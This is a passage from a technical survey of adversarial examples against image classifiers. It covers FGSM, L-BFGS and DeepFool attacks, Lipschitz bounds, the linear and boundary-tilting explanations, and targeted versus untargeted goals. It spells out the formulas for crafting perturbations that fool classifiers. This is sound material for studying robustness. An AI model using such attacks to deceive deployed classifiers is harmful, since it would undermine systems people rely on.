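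Accuracy on ordinary digits did not predict how hard a model was to fool. The two sigmoid networks made no errors on the training digits and very few on the test digits, yet one of them could be fooled with the smallest distortion of any model. The linear model with the strongest decay was the hardest to fool, but it also misclassified a fifth of ordinary test digits. Halving all the weights of a linear model would not make it harder to fool, because that halves both the gap between the scores and the rate at which the attacker closes it. The stronger decay must therefore have changed the relative sizes of the weights.

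The linear results received too little attention. Shallow softmax classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, but, as Goodfellow and colleagues complained, people often took the problem for a flaw of deep networks in particular.

### Why random noise does so much less

To test whether any disturbance of this size would make these classifiers fail, Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise, an independent random number for each pixel. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. It got none of the adversarial digits right, although people could read those easily.

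The weaker noise in the table above makes a fairer comparison. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is nearly twice as large as the distortion that defeated the network with 100 units per layer, but it caused no errors in that network. At 0.3, about five times the attack's distortion, the same network misclassified only 5% of the digits. The direction of the change must therefore matter much more than its size.

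Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much larger random noise must be than the smallest perturbation that changes the label. If the boundary between two classes is flat, only the part of a change that points straight at the boundary brings the image closer to it. In a space of d dimensions, a random perturbation has only about 1/√d of its length along any given direction, so it must be roughly √d times as long as the smallest one. That is 28 times for MNIST and 388 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the rule also holds for boundaries with small enough curvature, and their measurements on deep networks agreed with it closely.

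This helps explain the 51%. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a total length of about 28 on an MNIST image (before any clipping to the valid range), but it typically moves the image by only about 1 along the attacker's chosen direction. The attacks on the sigmoid networks moved it by 1.6 to 1.8. The noise looks far worse to a person because they see the changes to all 784 pixels.

An attacker can exploit this even when searching only within a random subspace of m dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues found that the factor then falls to √(d/m). If m is 1% of d, the attacker needs a perturbation about ten times as large as the minimum, which may still be hard to see in a complex photograph.

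### A limit on how much the layers can amplify

Szegedy and colleagues then asked how a small change in the input could become a large one in the output. Their tool was the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖

holds for every image x and every change r, where φ(x) is the network's output. If L is 5, no change can grow to more than five times its original length.

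Computing L for a whole network is hard, but each layer has a limit of its own. A typical layer computes max(0, Wx + b). The constant b cancels when one compares two inputs, and the matrix W stretches a difference by at most its largest singular value. Replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two outputs farther apart, and neither does max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch. The largest singular value of W is therefore an upper bound for the layer. One layer's output is the next layer's input, so multiplying the bounds gives a bound for the network. For AlexNet's five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, the published figures multiply to

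2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 790,000

This leaves out the normalisation layers, which have a factor of their own.

A small bound would be valuable. Suppose the correct class leads every other by a gap of 10 between the logits. A perturbation r can reduce that gap by at most √2 · L‖r‖, so the label is safe as long as

‖r‖ < 10 / (√2 · L)

With L = 1, no perturbation shorter than about 7 could change the label, which would rule out the ostrich images, whose perturbations had an average length of about 2.5. A gap of 10 would also be harder to produce in a network with so low a bound. With L = 790,000, the guarantee covers only perturbations shorter than 0.000009, whereas changing one colour value by a single brightness step gives a length of 0.004.

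But the large number doesn't prove that the network is unstable, because the true L may be far smaller. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two values by 10 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer multiplies only the second by 10. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, yet together they never stretch a change in the input by more than a factor of 10. Szegedy and colleagues said that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large ones don't imply that they exist. They suggested penalising the bounds during training.

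Later measurements confirm that the product can be a very loose bound. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) trace the first such bound for a neural network to Szegedy et al. and prove that finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with two layers. They also trained small networks with two inputs, for which a grid search gives a good estimate of the constant. The product was 33 and the estimate 6.6 with four layers, rising to about 19,000 and 17 with ten.

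Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied the convolutional part of a differently trained AlexNet, for which the product was about 2,500. They calculated how much the network can stretch a very small change around each of 500 ImageNet photographs, and the highest figure was 1.44. Most of the difference arises because the change that one layer stretches most is usually not one that the previous layer can produce, and because the steps that zero out or pool values tend to shrink distances.

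The statistician Cosma Shalizi had raised a related objection in slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), he called the Lipschitz explanation "not very persuasive", since the constant describes the whole input space rather than the area around any particular image. The local figures of Zou and colleagues address this objection better than the product does. Across a million random pairs of photographs, the output never changed by more than 0.0073 times the distance between the two images. For the worst tiny change to a single photograph, that ratio was about 200 times as large. When Zou and colleagues moved photographs along these most sensitive directions, AlexNet's label changed after a shift of around 1% of the image's length.

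### Rare but dense pockets

The results seemed contradictory, because the networks labeled nearly all new images correctly, yet virtually every image had a misclassified one very close to it. Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples might be so improbable that they almost never occur in a test set, but also dense, so that there is one near virtually every test image. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. There is a rational number between any two real numbers, but a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being rational. Elsewhere they described low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever find. They also said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

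The comparison with the rational numbers cannot be literally correct. A finite Lipschitz bound means that the logits change continuously, even though the label jumps. If a wrong class has the highest logit at some point, it also has the highest logit throughout a small ball around that point, and a random sample has some chance of landing in that ball. For the same reason, an image that the network labels correctly by a clear margin has a small ball around it with no errors, whereas the rational numbers leave no such gaps. The conjecture could still hold in a weaker form, in which regions of error with little total probability come close to almost every image.

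Shalizi's reading group discussed the idea in November 2014. Martin Azizyan, a member, remarked that a classifier could be wrong on a dense set of inputs without affecting its average error. Shalizi accepted the logic but wished "good luck" to anyone trying to prove that "a countable dense subset of adversarial dogs" exists. He thought the training data were more likely to be the cause. Even ten million images leave large gaps around each one, and training rewards correct answers on the images but not smooth behaviour between them. In that case the network "is doing exactly what it's designed to do". David Choi, another member, suspected a general effect of high dimensions, where most of a solid body's volume lies near its surface, so most points may be close to some boundary.

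Shalizi also wanted someone to try this on a support vector machine. Biggio and colleagues had already evaded several such machines with their gradient attack, but they didn't require the change to be invisible.

Tabacof and Valle tested whether the pockets are isolated points. They added random noise to each adversarial image and to its original, and recorded how often the label changed. They needed noise considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbation to move all the adversarial images out of their pockets. The pockets therefore have substantial width, although the label was even more stable around the original images.

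*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) gives some support to the claim that such errors are rare. Kindermans and Staats built an artificial visual task in which they knew the correct boundary between the classes. They found adversarial errors almost everywhere, often obvious ones. When they allowed only altered images that the task itself could have produced, 90% of the errors disappeared, and most of the rest lay close to the true boundary, where people also find the images difficult. An ordinary test set contains only images that the task could have produced, so it would miss most of these errors. It is uncertain how far this applies to photographs, because nobody can define exactly which images count as natural.

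There is less support for the idea that the pockets have an unusual shape. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from the flat boundary that Fawzi and colleagues had analysed. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the nearest error must lie at a distance of

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

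where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this gives 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 away from the original, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the noisy copies that revealed it.

Ford and colleagues tested this prediction by attacking several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and most of the results were close to it. In one example, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack on the same photograph found an error at only 0.024, where the network classified the image as an indri, a kind of lemur. In the two-dimensional slices they plotted, the errors from noise and from the attack belonged to the same connected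 region, which had a nearly straight edge.

On this evidence, the errors near an image mostly belong to broad regions that noise can also reach, though much less efficiently than an attacker can. Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar argument in 2014, replying that ordinary linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples.

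## Goodfellow et al. (2014): the linear explanation and the one-step attack

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have adversarial examples because they are too linear, not because they are highly non-linear, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested. In a linear model, each input value contributes to the score independently, so an attacker can change hundreds of values slightly and the effects add up. This argument led to an attack that computes the gradient only once, whereas the L-BFGS search recomputes it at every step.

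### Many small changes that add up

A linear model gives an input x the score w·x, the weighted sum of its values. If the attacker adds a perturbation η, the score changes by w·η. Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most ε, which is a limit on the max norm. The best way to raise the score is then to increase every input that has a positive weight by ε and decrease every input that has a negative weight by ε:

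η = ε sign(w)

Input i adds ε|wᵢ| to the score. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the total shift is εmn.

For an MNIST digit with n = 784, m = 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the shift is 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.25, most of the contributions cancel and the shift is much smaller. When all the weights have the same size, this random shift is typically εm√n, or 0.35 here. The attacker's shift is √n = 28 times larger, the same factor that Fawzi and colleagues later derived for flat boundaries.

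The shift in the score grows with the number of inputs, even if the max norm of the perturbation stays the same. With the same average weight and a change of 1/255 per value, the score would move by 0.15 for an MNIST digit and by about 30 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that even a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. They compared this to "accidental steganography" (steganography is the practice of hiding messages in pictures). The model responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights, even if other patterns in the image are much stronger.

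### From weights to gradients

A neural network has no single list of weights that connects its inputs to its output. Close to a given image x, however, its loss J is approximately linear:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g·η

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker wants to make g·η as large as possible without changing any value by more than ε. This is the earlier problem with g in place of w, so the solution is

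η = ε sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. If three pixels have gradients of 0.5, −0.02 and 0, the attack raises the first by ε, lowers the second by ε and leaves the third alone. Changing the second pixel has little effect, but a max-norm limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can still change the others just as much. Under an L2 limit, changing one pixel more means changing the others less, and the best step is in the direction of the gradient itself.

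The approximation is good only if the network is nearly linear around the image. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to be, because designers choose nearly linear parts to make networks easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Sigmoid units are curved, but researchers tune sigmoid networks so that the units operate most of the time in the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight. The paper concludes that easily optimised models are also easy to perturb.

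For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM is exact. If y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

The loss rises whenever y(w·x + b) falls, and no permitted perturbation lowers that quantity more than −yε sign(w). The worst possible loss is therefore

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. (The formula in the paper also multiplies the ε term by y, which is right only when y = 1.) With more than two classes FGSM is already an approximation for a linear model, because the perturbation that most favours one wrong class differs from the one that most favours another. In a deep network the gradient itself also changes on the way from x to x + η, as units switch on and off.

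FGSM is an untargeted attack. It raises the loss on the correct label without specifying which wrong label the model should predict instead. A small change to the formula makes the attack targeted.

### Error rates at a stated ε

Goodfellow and colleagues fixed ε and reported how many test images each model then got wrong, and how much probability it gave to the wrong labels on average:

| Model | Images | ε | Errors under FGSM | Confidence in the errors |
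|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, only 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The maxout network misclassified about 1% of ordinary test digits, and the logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary 3s and 7s. Logistic regression uses the same weights for every image, so the attack adds one fixed pattern to all the 3s and subtracts it from all the 7s, or the reverse. For CIFAR-10, the network received preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so ε = 0.1 limited the change in each value to about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the brightness range.

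The paper's best-known example is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, labelled a gibbon after an FGSM step with ε = 0.007. On GoogLeNet's input scale, that is about the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 image by one brightness step produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, less than the average of 2.5 for the ostrich images. The panda is a single example, any wrong label would have counted as a success, and the paper gives no error rate for ImageNet.

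The MNIST results are not comparable with those of Szegedy and colleagues either. A limit of 0.25 per pixel allows an L2 length of up to 7, about four times the 1.6 to 1.8 at which L-BFGS fooled their sigmoid networks. Those lengths are averages over training digits, while the FGSM figures are error rates on test digits. An error rate of 89.4% therefore does not show that the maxout network was harder to fool than the sigmoid networks, or that one gradient step finds changes as small as a long search does. Some of the sign step's L2 length goes to pixels that barely affect the score. If a linear model's weights follow a normal distribution, the sign step moves the score only 80% as far as a step of equal L2 length along the weights.

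### Tests of rival explanations

If linearity is the cause, a strongly non-linear model should behave differently. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow RBF network, which gives a class a high probability only near a stored point for that class. At ε = 0.25 the network mislabelled 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune" because the networks have low confidence when they are fooled.

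That word overstates the result, since the model still got more than half of the digits wrong. The test was also lenient, because a single step along the first gradient works better against a linear model than a curved one. Biggio and colleagues had already evaded several RBF classifiers by repeating the step. RBF networks also do not generalise well to new images. When Goodfellow's team tried deeper networks with similar units, every version non-linear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training set.

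The linear account also predicts that models will be overconfident on meaningless inputs, because a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data. The researchers gave MNIST classifiers 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever a model assigned any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network failed on 98.35% of the images, softmax regression on 59.8% and the RBF network on none. These results fit the prediction, although the deep maxout network did considerably worse than softmax regression, the truly linear model.

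Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the idea that classifiers fail because they learn only to tell digits apart, without learning what a digit looks like. A generative model, which learns the distribution of the images themselves, might be confident only about real digits. The one they tried, a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, misclassified only 0.88% of ordinary test digits but 97.5% of the altered ones at ε = 0.25. They allowed that some other kind of generative training might still help.

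The researchers tested whether averaging several networks would cancel out the weaknesses specific to each one. They trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and combined their outputs. The combined model made errors on 91.1% of digits altered to fool all twelve together, and on 87.9% of digits altered to fool only one of them. The second result shows that the networks largely share the same weaknesses.

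Training on noisy images did not help either. The error rate under FGSM was still 86.2% when the training noise moved each pixel up or down by ε at random, and 90.4% when the noise was drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε. Random noise changes any weighted sum by zero on average, so this training rarely exposes a network to the harmful directions.

Finally, Goodfellow and colleagues tested the suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples lie in pockets. They moved an image of a 4 forwards and backwards along the FGSM direction and plotted the network's ten logits against ε. The logits followed straight lines with a few bends. The network gave the correct label only in a narrow band around the original image and gave wrong labels over wide ranges of ε. One image is not conclusive evidence, but later noise experiments by Tabacof and Valle and by Ford and colleagues also found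 broad regions of error.

### Whether larger images are easier to attack

Tanay and Griffin (2016) made the first detailed criticism, in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They accept that the shift εmn grows with the number of inputs, but point out that the ordinary score w·x grows too, if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The label changes only when the shift exceeds the gap between the score and the boundary, and the ratio of the shift to that gap stays constant.

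To illustrate this, Tanay and Griffin trained linear SVMs to tell 3s from 7s, one on images of 28 by 28 pixels and the other on copies enlarged to 200 by 200, with a little noise added to both sets. Both models had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits required perturbations with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The RMS change per pixel was 0.16 in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

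They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In each 100 by 100 pixel image, the left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near 0 for the left half and near 1 for the right. Changing all 5,000 pixels on the right by 0.25 moves the score by about 1,250, but the boundary is about 2,500 away. To reach it, the attacker has to turn the right half medium grey, and a person would then also place the image between the classes.

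Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected the original argument in a different way. The standard method of initialising a network draws each weight at random with a variance of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√n, and the shift becomes

ε × (1/√n) × n = ε√n

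If typical input values are around 1, the ordinary score also stays around 1 whatever the image size. With ε = 0.01, the shift is about 0.28 for 784 inputs and 3.9 for 150,528, the number of values in a 224 by 224 colour image. They prove that the same √n growth holds at initialisation for a broad class of multilayer ReLU networks, including convolutional ones.

To find out whether the effect persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, then trained networks with equal numbers of parameters on each size. The networks were equally accurate at every size, but the sum of the absolute gradient entries grew in proportion to √n, so more of the larger images were vulnerable. Training on adversarial examples weakened this growth, and strong enough adversarial training removed it, but accuracy fell somewhat.

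Both studies enlarged images without adding information but reached opposite results, probably because contributions to the ordinary score combine differently in the two kinds of model. In the SVM, neighbouring pixels have similar values and similar weights, so an ordinary digit's contributions add up in much the same way as the attacker's. In a freshly initialised network, the weights have random signs, so an ordinary image's contributions mostly cancel while the attacker's never do. Training seems to leave much of this randomness in place. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients became smaller on the training images but larger on test images, which suggested to them that networks tend to keep their initial gradient properties away from the training data. A large number of inputs therefore makes networks trained in the usual way more vulnerable, but it does not do so for every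 linear model.

### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed a different cause. Images of digits fill only a thin part of the space of all possible images. Training requires the boundary to separate the classes within that part, but the boundary extends beyond it, where no training image constrains its angle. If the boundary tilts far enough, it can pass very close to all the images and still separate them correctly.

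Their analysis starts from the nearest-centroid classifier, which compares an image with the average image of each class and picks the closer one. Its boundary crosses the line between the two averages at the midpoint, at a right angle. If D is the distance between the averages and another boundary through the midpoint leans away from this one by an angle δ, its distance from either average is

(D/2) cos δ

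At δ = 0 this is half the distance between the classes, and at 87° it is only about a twentieth of that.

Tilting the boundary has little effect on accuracy if it tilts along a direction in which the images hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin give an example with normally distributed data that has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the second direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. If the first direction joins the class averages, the tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to them.

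Training can tilt the boundary when the algorithm has to fit every training example. In the black-and-white problem, the researchers replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that no rule could label all new images correctly. An SVM that was allowed some training errors stayed within 3° of the nearest-centroid boundary, while one that had to separate every training image tilted 87° away from it. The tilted SVM's adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like random noise, as GoogLeNet's do, even though the SVM was linear.

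On 3s and 7s, the angle rose from about 4° with the strongest regularisation (the pressure towards simple solutions during training) to about 83° with the weakest. Test error was lowest in between. Some leaning therefore improves accuracy, but it also brings adversarial examples. Leaning further only fits the training set more closely. The linear results of Szegedy and colleagues are consistent with this, since their most strongly regularised model was the hardest to fool but also the least accurate.

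Tanay and Griffin also objected to using logistic regression as evidence about deep networks. The perturbation that fools it on 3s and 7s is visible and resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, so in their view it has little in common with the invisible, noise-like changes that fool GoogLeNet. But their own experiment with the noisy training images shows that noise-like changes can also fool a linear model if it overfits.

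They could only hypothesise that a curved version of the same tilting affects deep networks, and they did not know how to regularise the networks against it. Even in the linear case, overfitting is not the whole explanation. When they rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, the test error fell to 1.2%, but the angle rose to about 86°. Rescaling had magnified pixels at the edge of the image that hardly vary, so the model gave them large weights. A classifier can therefore do better on new images and still have very strong adversarial examples.

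### Counting the bends

A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear. It follows one linear formula while the same units are active, and changes to another when a unit switches on or off. Read strictly, the linear explanation implies that an image and its FGSM version lie in the same piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* with a method that finds every switch on the straight line between two images.

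In the first layer, the input to each unit changes at a constant rate along the line. If it goes from q at the original image to r at the altered one, with opposite signs, the unit switches at the fraction

α = −q / (r − q)

of the distance. A unit whose input goes from −1 to 3 switches on a quarter of the way along. These points divide the line into segments, and the method repeats the calculation for the next layer within each segment, until it has passed through the whole network.

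The original image and the adversarial one were typically many pieces apart. The line from the original image to the FGSM image also crossed more pieces than a line of the same length in a random direction, by a median factor of 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that adversarial examples are associated with unusually non-linear directions, and that their results falsify the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

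The number of pieces alone does not show that the linear approximation is poor, because a gentle curve made of a thousand short segments can stay close to a straight line, while a single sharp bend can move away from it quickly. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the attack needs only a reasonably constant gradient, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way. The average difference was over 250%, which is much stronger evidence against the approximation than the number of pieces.

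The attack can still work when the gradient changes between the two images. Its success depends on the slope along the line between them, and the gradient can change greatly in the thousands of other directions without affecting that slope. The slope may also become steeper along the way, in which case the attack does better than the linear approximation predicts. The measurements show that the network is not exactly linear between the two images. They don't establish whether the first gradient is a good guide to where the errors are, but the success of FGSM suggests that it often is.

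### What survives of the linear account

How linear a network looks depends on the size of the step. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several methods and attacked them with changes of at most 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's gradients almost completely determined how many images were vulnerable, regardless of the training method. Penalising large gradients during training also protected the networks against multi-step attacks. At this scale, most of the vulnerability comes from the slope at the original image. Sotoudeh and Thakur's example of a bird classified as a cat used a step of 3%, which is long enough for many more units to switch.

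*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) restricts the linear hypothesis to the neighbourhood of images in which the network recognises an object. The restricted hypothesis had prediction errors there that were orders of magnitude smaller than those of the hypothesis that the network is linear everywhere.

The phrase "too linear" is misleading in one respect, because networks trained to resist attacks can be more linear than ordinary ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that paths through the input space crossed fewer linear pieces in CIFAR-10 networks trained this way. Along the FGSM direction, ordinary networks had a median of 3.4 times as many pieces as networks trained with one such method, DiffAI. A network is vulnerable when the slope of its score is steep and stays steep as far as the boundary. If the slope is gentle, the attacker has to change the input a lot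 to change the score by much, even when the score is perfectly linear.

There are now proofs that this happens in untrained networks. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with random weights and a single output whose sign gives the label. They scaled the input x to a length of √n. The output and the length of its gradient are then both around 1, and the gradient hardly changes until the input has moved a distance comparable to √n. A step of roughly constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to change the sign. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − γ, a single step of length at most

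C √log(1/γ)

changes the label, where C does not depend on n. For an input of 150,528 values, √n is 388, so a step of length 2 would be about half a percent of the input's length. The theorem requires that the number of hidden units not grow exponentially with n, and the version for ReLU units also requires more hidden units than inputs.

Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the linear hypothesis. They add that, for ReLU networks of this kind, one direction would work for different inputs, much as a single pattern fools logistic regression on all the 3s. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the one-step result to fully connected networks with more layers. It also distinguishes the existence of adversarial examples from the ease of finding them. Geometric arguments about high-dimensional spaces can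 show that most inputs have errors close to them, but they do not explain why one gradient calculation is enough to reach those errors. Near-linearity does explain this, although the proofs cover only untrained networks with random weights.

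## Any wrong class or a chosen one: definitions and direct comparisons

FGSM pushes an image away from its correct label without choosing the new one. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS to search for the nearest image that the model would give a particular label. Two published results may therefore differ because of the attacker's goal rather than the model or the attack method.

### Two goals, each in two forms

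Let y be the correct label of an image x, t a wrong label that the attacker has chosen, and f(x) the label that the model outputs. An attacker who wants the smallest possible perturbation solves one of these problems:

any wrong class: minimise ‖r‖, subject to f(x + r) ≠ y

a chosen class: minimise ‖r‖, subject to f(x + r) = t

An attacker with a fixed limit ε works with the loss instead, and checks the label afterwards:

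any wrong class: maximise loss(x + r, y), subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε

a chosen class: minimise loss(x + r, t), subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε

In every case, x + r must be a valid image. Carlini and colleagues list both forms as common definitions of a model's robustness. One uses the average or median smallest distance, and the other uses the average of the worst loss within the limit.

An image has a wrong label if it has the label t for some t other than y. The set of all errors is therefore the union of the sets for the individual wrong labels, and the distance to the nearest error is

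d(any) = the smallest d(t) over all t ≠ y

where d(t) is the distance to the nearest image labelled t. A chosen class can be as close as the nearest error, but never closer. The same holds for a fixed ε, since every perturbation that reaches t within the limit also counts as an untargeted success. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient, and often less accurate, way of attacking every target and keeping the closest result.

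Papers differ on how to treat images that the model already gets wrong. Carlini and Wagner note that if a model is right only 80% of the time, a fifth of the images need no change to produce an error, which lowers the average untargeted distance. Some papers leave those images out. Others count any change of the model's current label as a success, even if that label was already wrong.

With two classes, as in a spam filter, causing any error and causing a chosen one are the same goal. An attacker can raise the loss for the correct label, log(1 + exp(−m)), or lower the loss for the wrong label, log(1 + exp(m)), where m is the correct logit minus the other one. Both mean reducing m, so a sign step is the same either way. Only the length of the gradient differs. At m = 7, the loss for the correct label changes by about 0.001 per unit of m, and the loss for the wrong label by about 0.999.

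### A worked example with three classes

Suppose a linear model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and scores three classes, A, B and C. The scores are x₁ for A, x₂ for B and −x₁ for C. At the point (2, 1) the scores are 2, 1 and −2, so the model chooses A.

To get the label B, the attacker needs x₂ to be larger than x₁. The nearest point on the boundary is (1.5, 1.5), at an L2 distance of 0.71, and reaching it changes each value by 0.5.

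C is harder to reach because its score has to beat both of the others. It beats A when x₁ is below 0, and it beats B when x₁ + x₂ is below 0. Lowering x₁ from 2 to 0 brings C level with A, but B then has the highest score. The shortest route to the line where C and B tie ends at (0.5, −0.5), where the label is still A. The nearest point where neither A nor B outscores C is (0, 0).

| Point | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Label | L2 distance | Max norm |
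|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −2 | A | 0 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | A and B tie | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | B | 2.00 | 2 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | A | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | all three tie | 2.24 | 2 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | A and C tie | 2.83 | 2 |

C is therefore about three times as far away as B in L2 (2.24 against 0.71) and four times as far in the max norm (2 against 0.5).

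The two goals also require different directions. At (2, 1) the softmax probabilities are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the gradient of the loss for A is about (−0.29, 0.27). FGSM therefore lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by ε each. The label becomes B once ε passes 0.5, but no ε in this direction makes it C, because B's score of 1 + ε is always higher than C's score of ε − 2.

To target C, the attacker lowers the loss for C, whose gradient is about (1.71, 0.27). The sign step is now (−ε, −ε), which changes the label to C once ε exceeds 2. Until then the label stays A, because lowering both values equally keeps A one point ahead of B. With ε = 1, an attacker who targets C causes no error, while one who accepts any error changes the label to B.

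### DeepFool and the nearest error

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, designed an attack for the untargeted minimum-distance problem. They begin with a linear model, where the L2 distance at which class k draws level with the current class y is

|z_k − z_y| / ‖w_k − w_y‖₂

Here z is a class's score and w is its list of weights. The attack computes this distance for every other class and moves the input to the nearest boundary. In the example, the distance is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for B and 4/2 = 2 for C, so the attack moves the input by (−0.5, +0.5) to the boundary with B.

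The formula gives a distance of 2 for C, less than the true 2.24, because it ignores B. This doesn't matter for an untargeted attack, since every point beyond the boundary is an error, whichever class the model assigns. For a linear model, the set of all errors is a nonconvex union of half-spaces, each with a simple formula for its nearest point. The region of a single target is an intersection of half-spaces, so one such formula is generally not enough to find its nearest point.

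For a neural network, DeepFool treats the logits as linear around the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the image has crossed the boundary. A max-norm version replaces the L2 norm in the formula with the sum of absolute values and moves every input value by the same amount. In the example, this version moves in the same direction as FGSM but also calculates the step size.

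DeepFool needs a gradient for each class it considers, which takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of a widely used collection of attacks, lists the number of classes to test against as a setting. It also notes that DeepFool cannot target a class the attacker chooses.

On a convolutional MNIST network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 20% of the image's length, compared with 25% for L-BFGS and 100% for FGSM. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool and L-BFGS were almost equal, at 2.3% and 2.4%, but DeepFool took about one second per image and L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% and FGSM's 4.7%.

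The comparison favours DeepFool in two ways. FGSM limits the max norm, so its perturbations are bound to be long in L2, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that caused errors on 90% of the images. Szegedy and colleagues defined L-BFGS to find perturbations that produce a fixed label, so some of their extra length may come from having to reach that label. DeepFool is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say it may miss the smallest perturbation.

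### How the target disappeared and came back

Research on attacks did not progress from causing any error to causing a chosen one. The L-BFGS attack of 2013 had a target, although most of the statistics in that paper count any wrong answer. FGSM dropped the target in 2014 and later papers restored it. Some of them make the change hard to see. Carlini and Wagner, for example, present FGSM with a target label t and a minus sign,

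x′ = x − ε sign(∇ loss(x, t))

whereas the original formula raises the loss for the correct label.

Goodfellow and colleagues did use a target in the appendix of the FGSM paper, but for a different kind of input. A "fooling image" looks like nothing in particular to a person, but a network confidently assigns it to a class. Earlier researchers had produced such images for chosen classes by simulated evolution, over tens of thousands of generations. Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise and took one step along the gradient of the chosen class's probability. (The text describes a step along the plain gradient, but a caption describes a step along the gradient's sign.) If the step failed, they drew new noise and tried again.

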